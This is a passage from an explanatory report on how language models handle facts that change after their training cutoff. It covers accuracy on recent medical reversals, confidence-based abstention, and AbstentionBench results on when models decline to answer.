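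Ahmed and colleagues also tested models, without giving them any documents, on recent and long-established medical reversals. Twelve models were nearly perfect on the established ones, but accuracy on the recent ones was 61 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 76 per cent for GPT-4o and 87 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. This is consistent with drift, but the two sets contain different questions, and the recent ones may be harder for other reasons.

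### Declining to answer

A model that cannot search can decline to answer or warn that its answer may be outdated. Confidence alone doesn't work well for deciding when to do so. If the model in the earlier example declines whenever its confidence is below 80 per cent, it answers every question after two years and gets 39 per cent wrong. If all its confidence scores are lowered by the average rate of change, to 61 per cent, it declines every question, even those about capital cities.

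A program that relied on the model's own claims of ignorance to discard answers would also lose many correct ones. GPT-5 gave the right value for most of the financial facts that it claimed not to know.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should decline or answer with reservations. In one group of questions, the answers had changed since the latest training cutoff among the models. On these, models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to abstain less when they should. Across all kinds of unanswerable question, including those with missing information or false premises, extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24 per cent on average. A carefully written instruction increased abstention. Most of the models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

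The scoring requires information that a model without search doesn't have, because a question counts as one to decline only if its answer has changed. When only one of two equally changeable facts has changed since the model's cutoff, the model can at best attach the same warning to both, such as the date of its information. The scoring then counts the warning as right for one and needless for the other.
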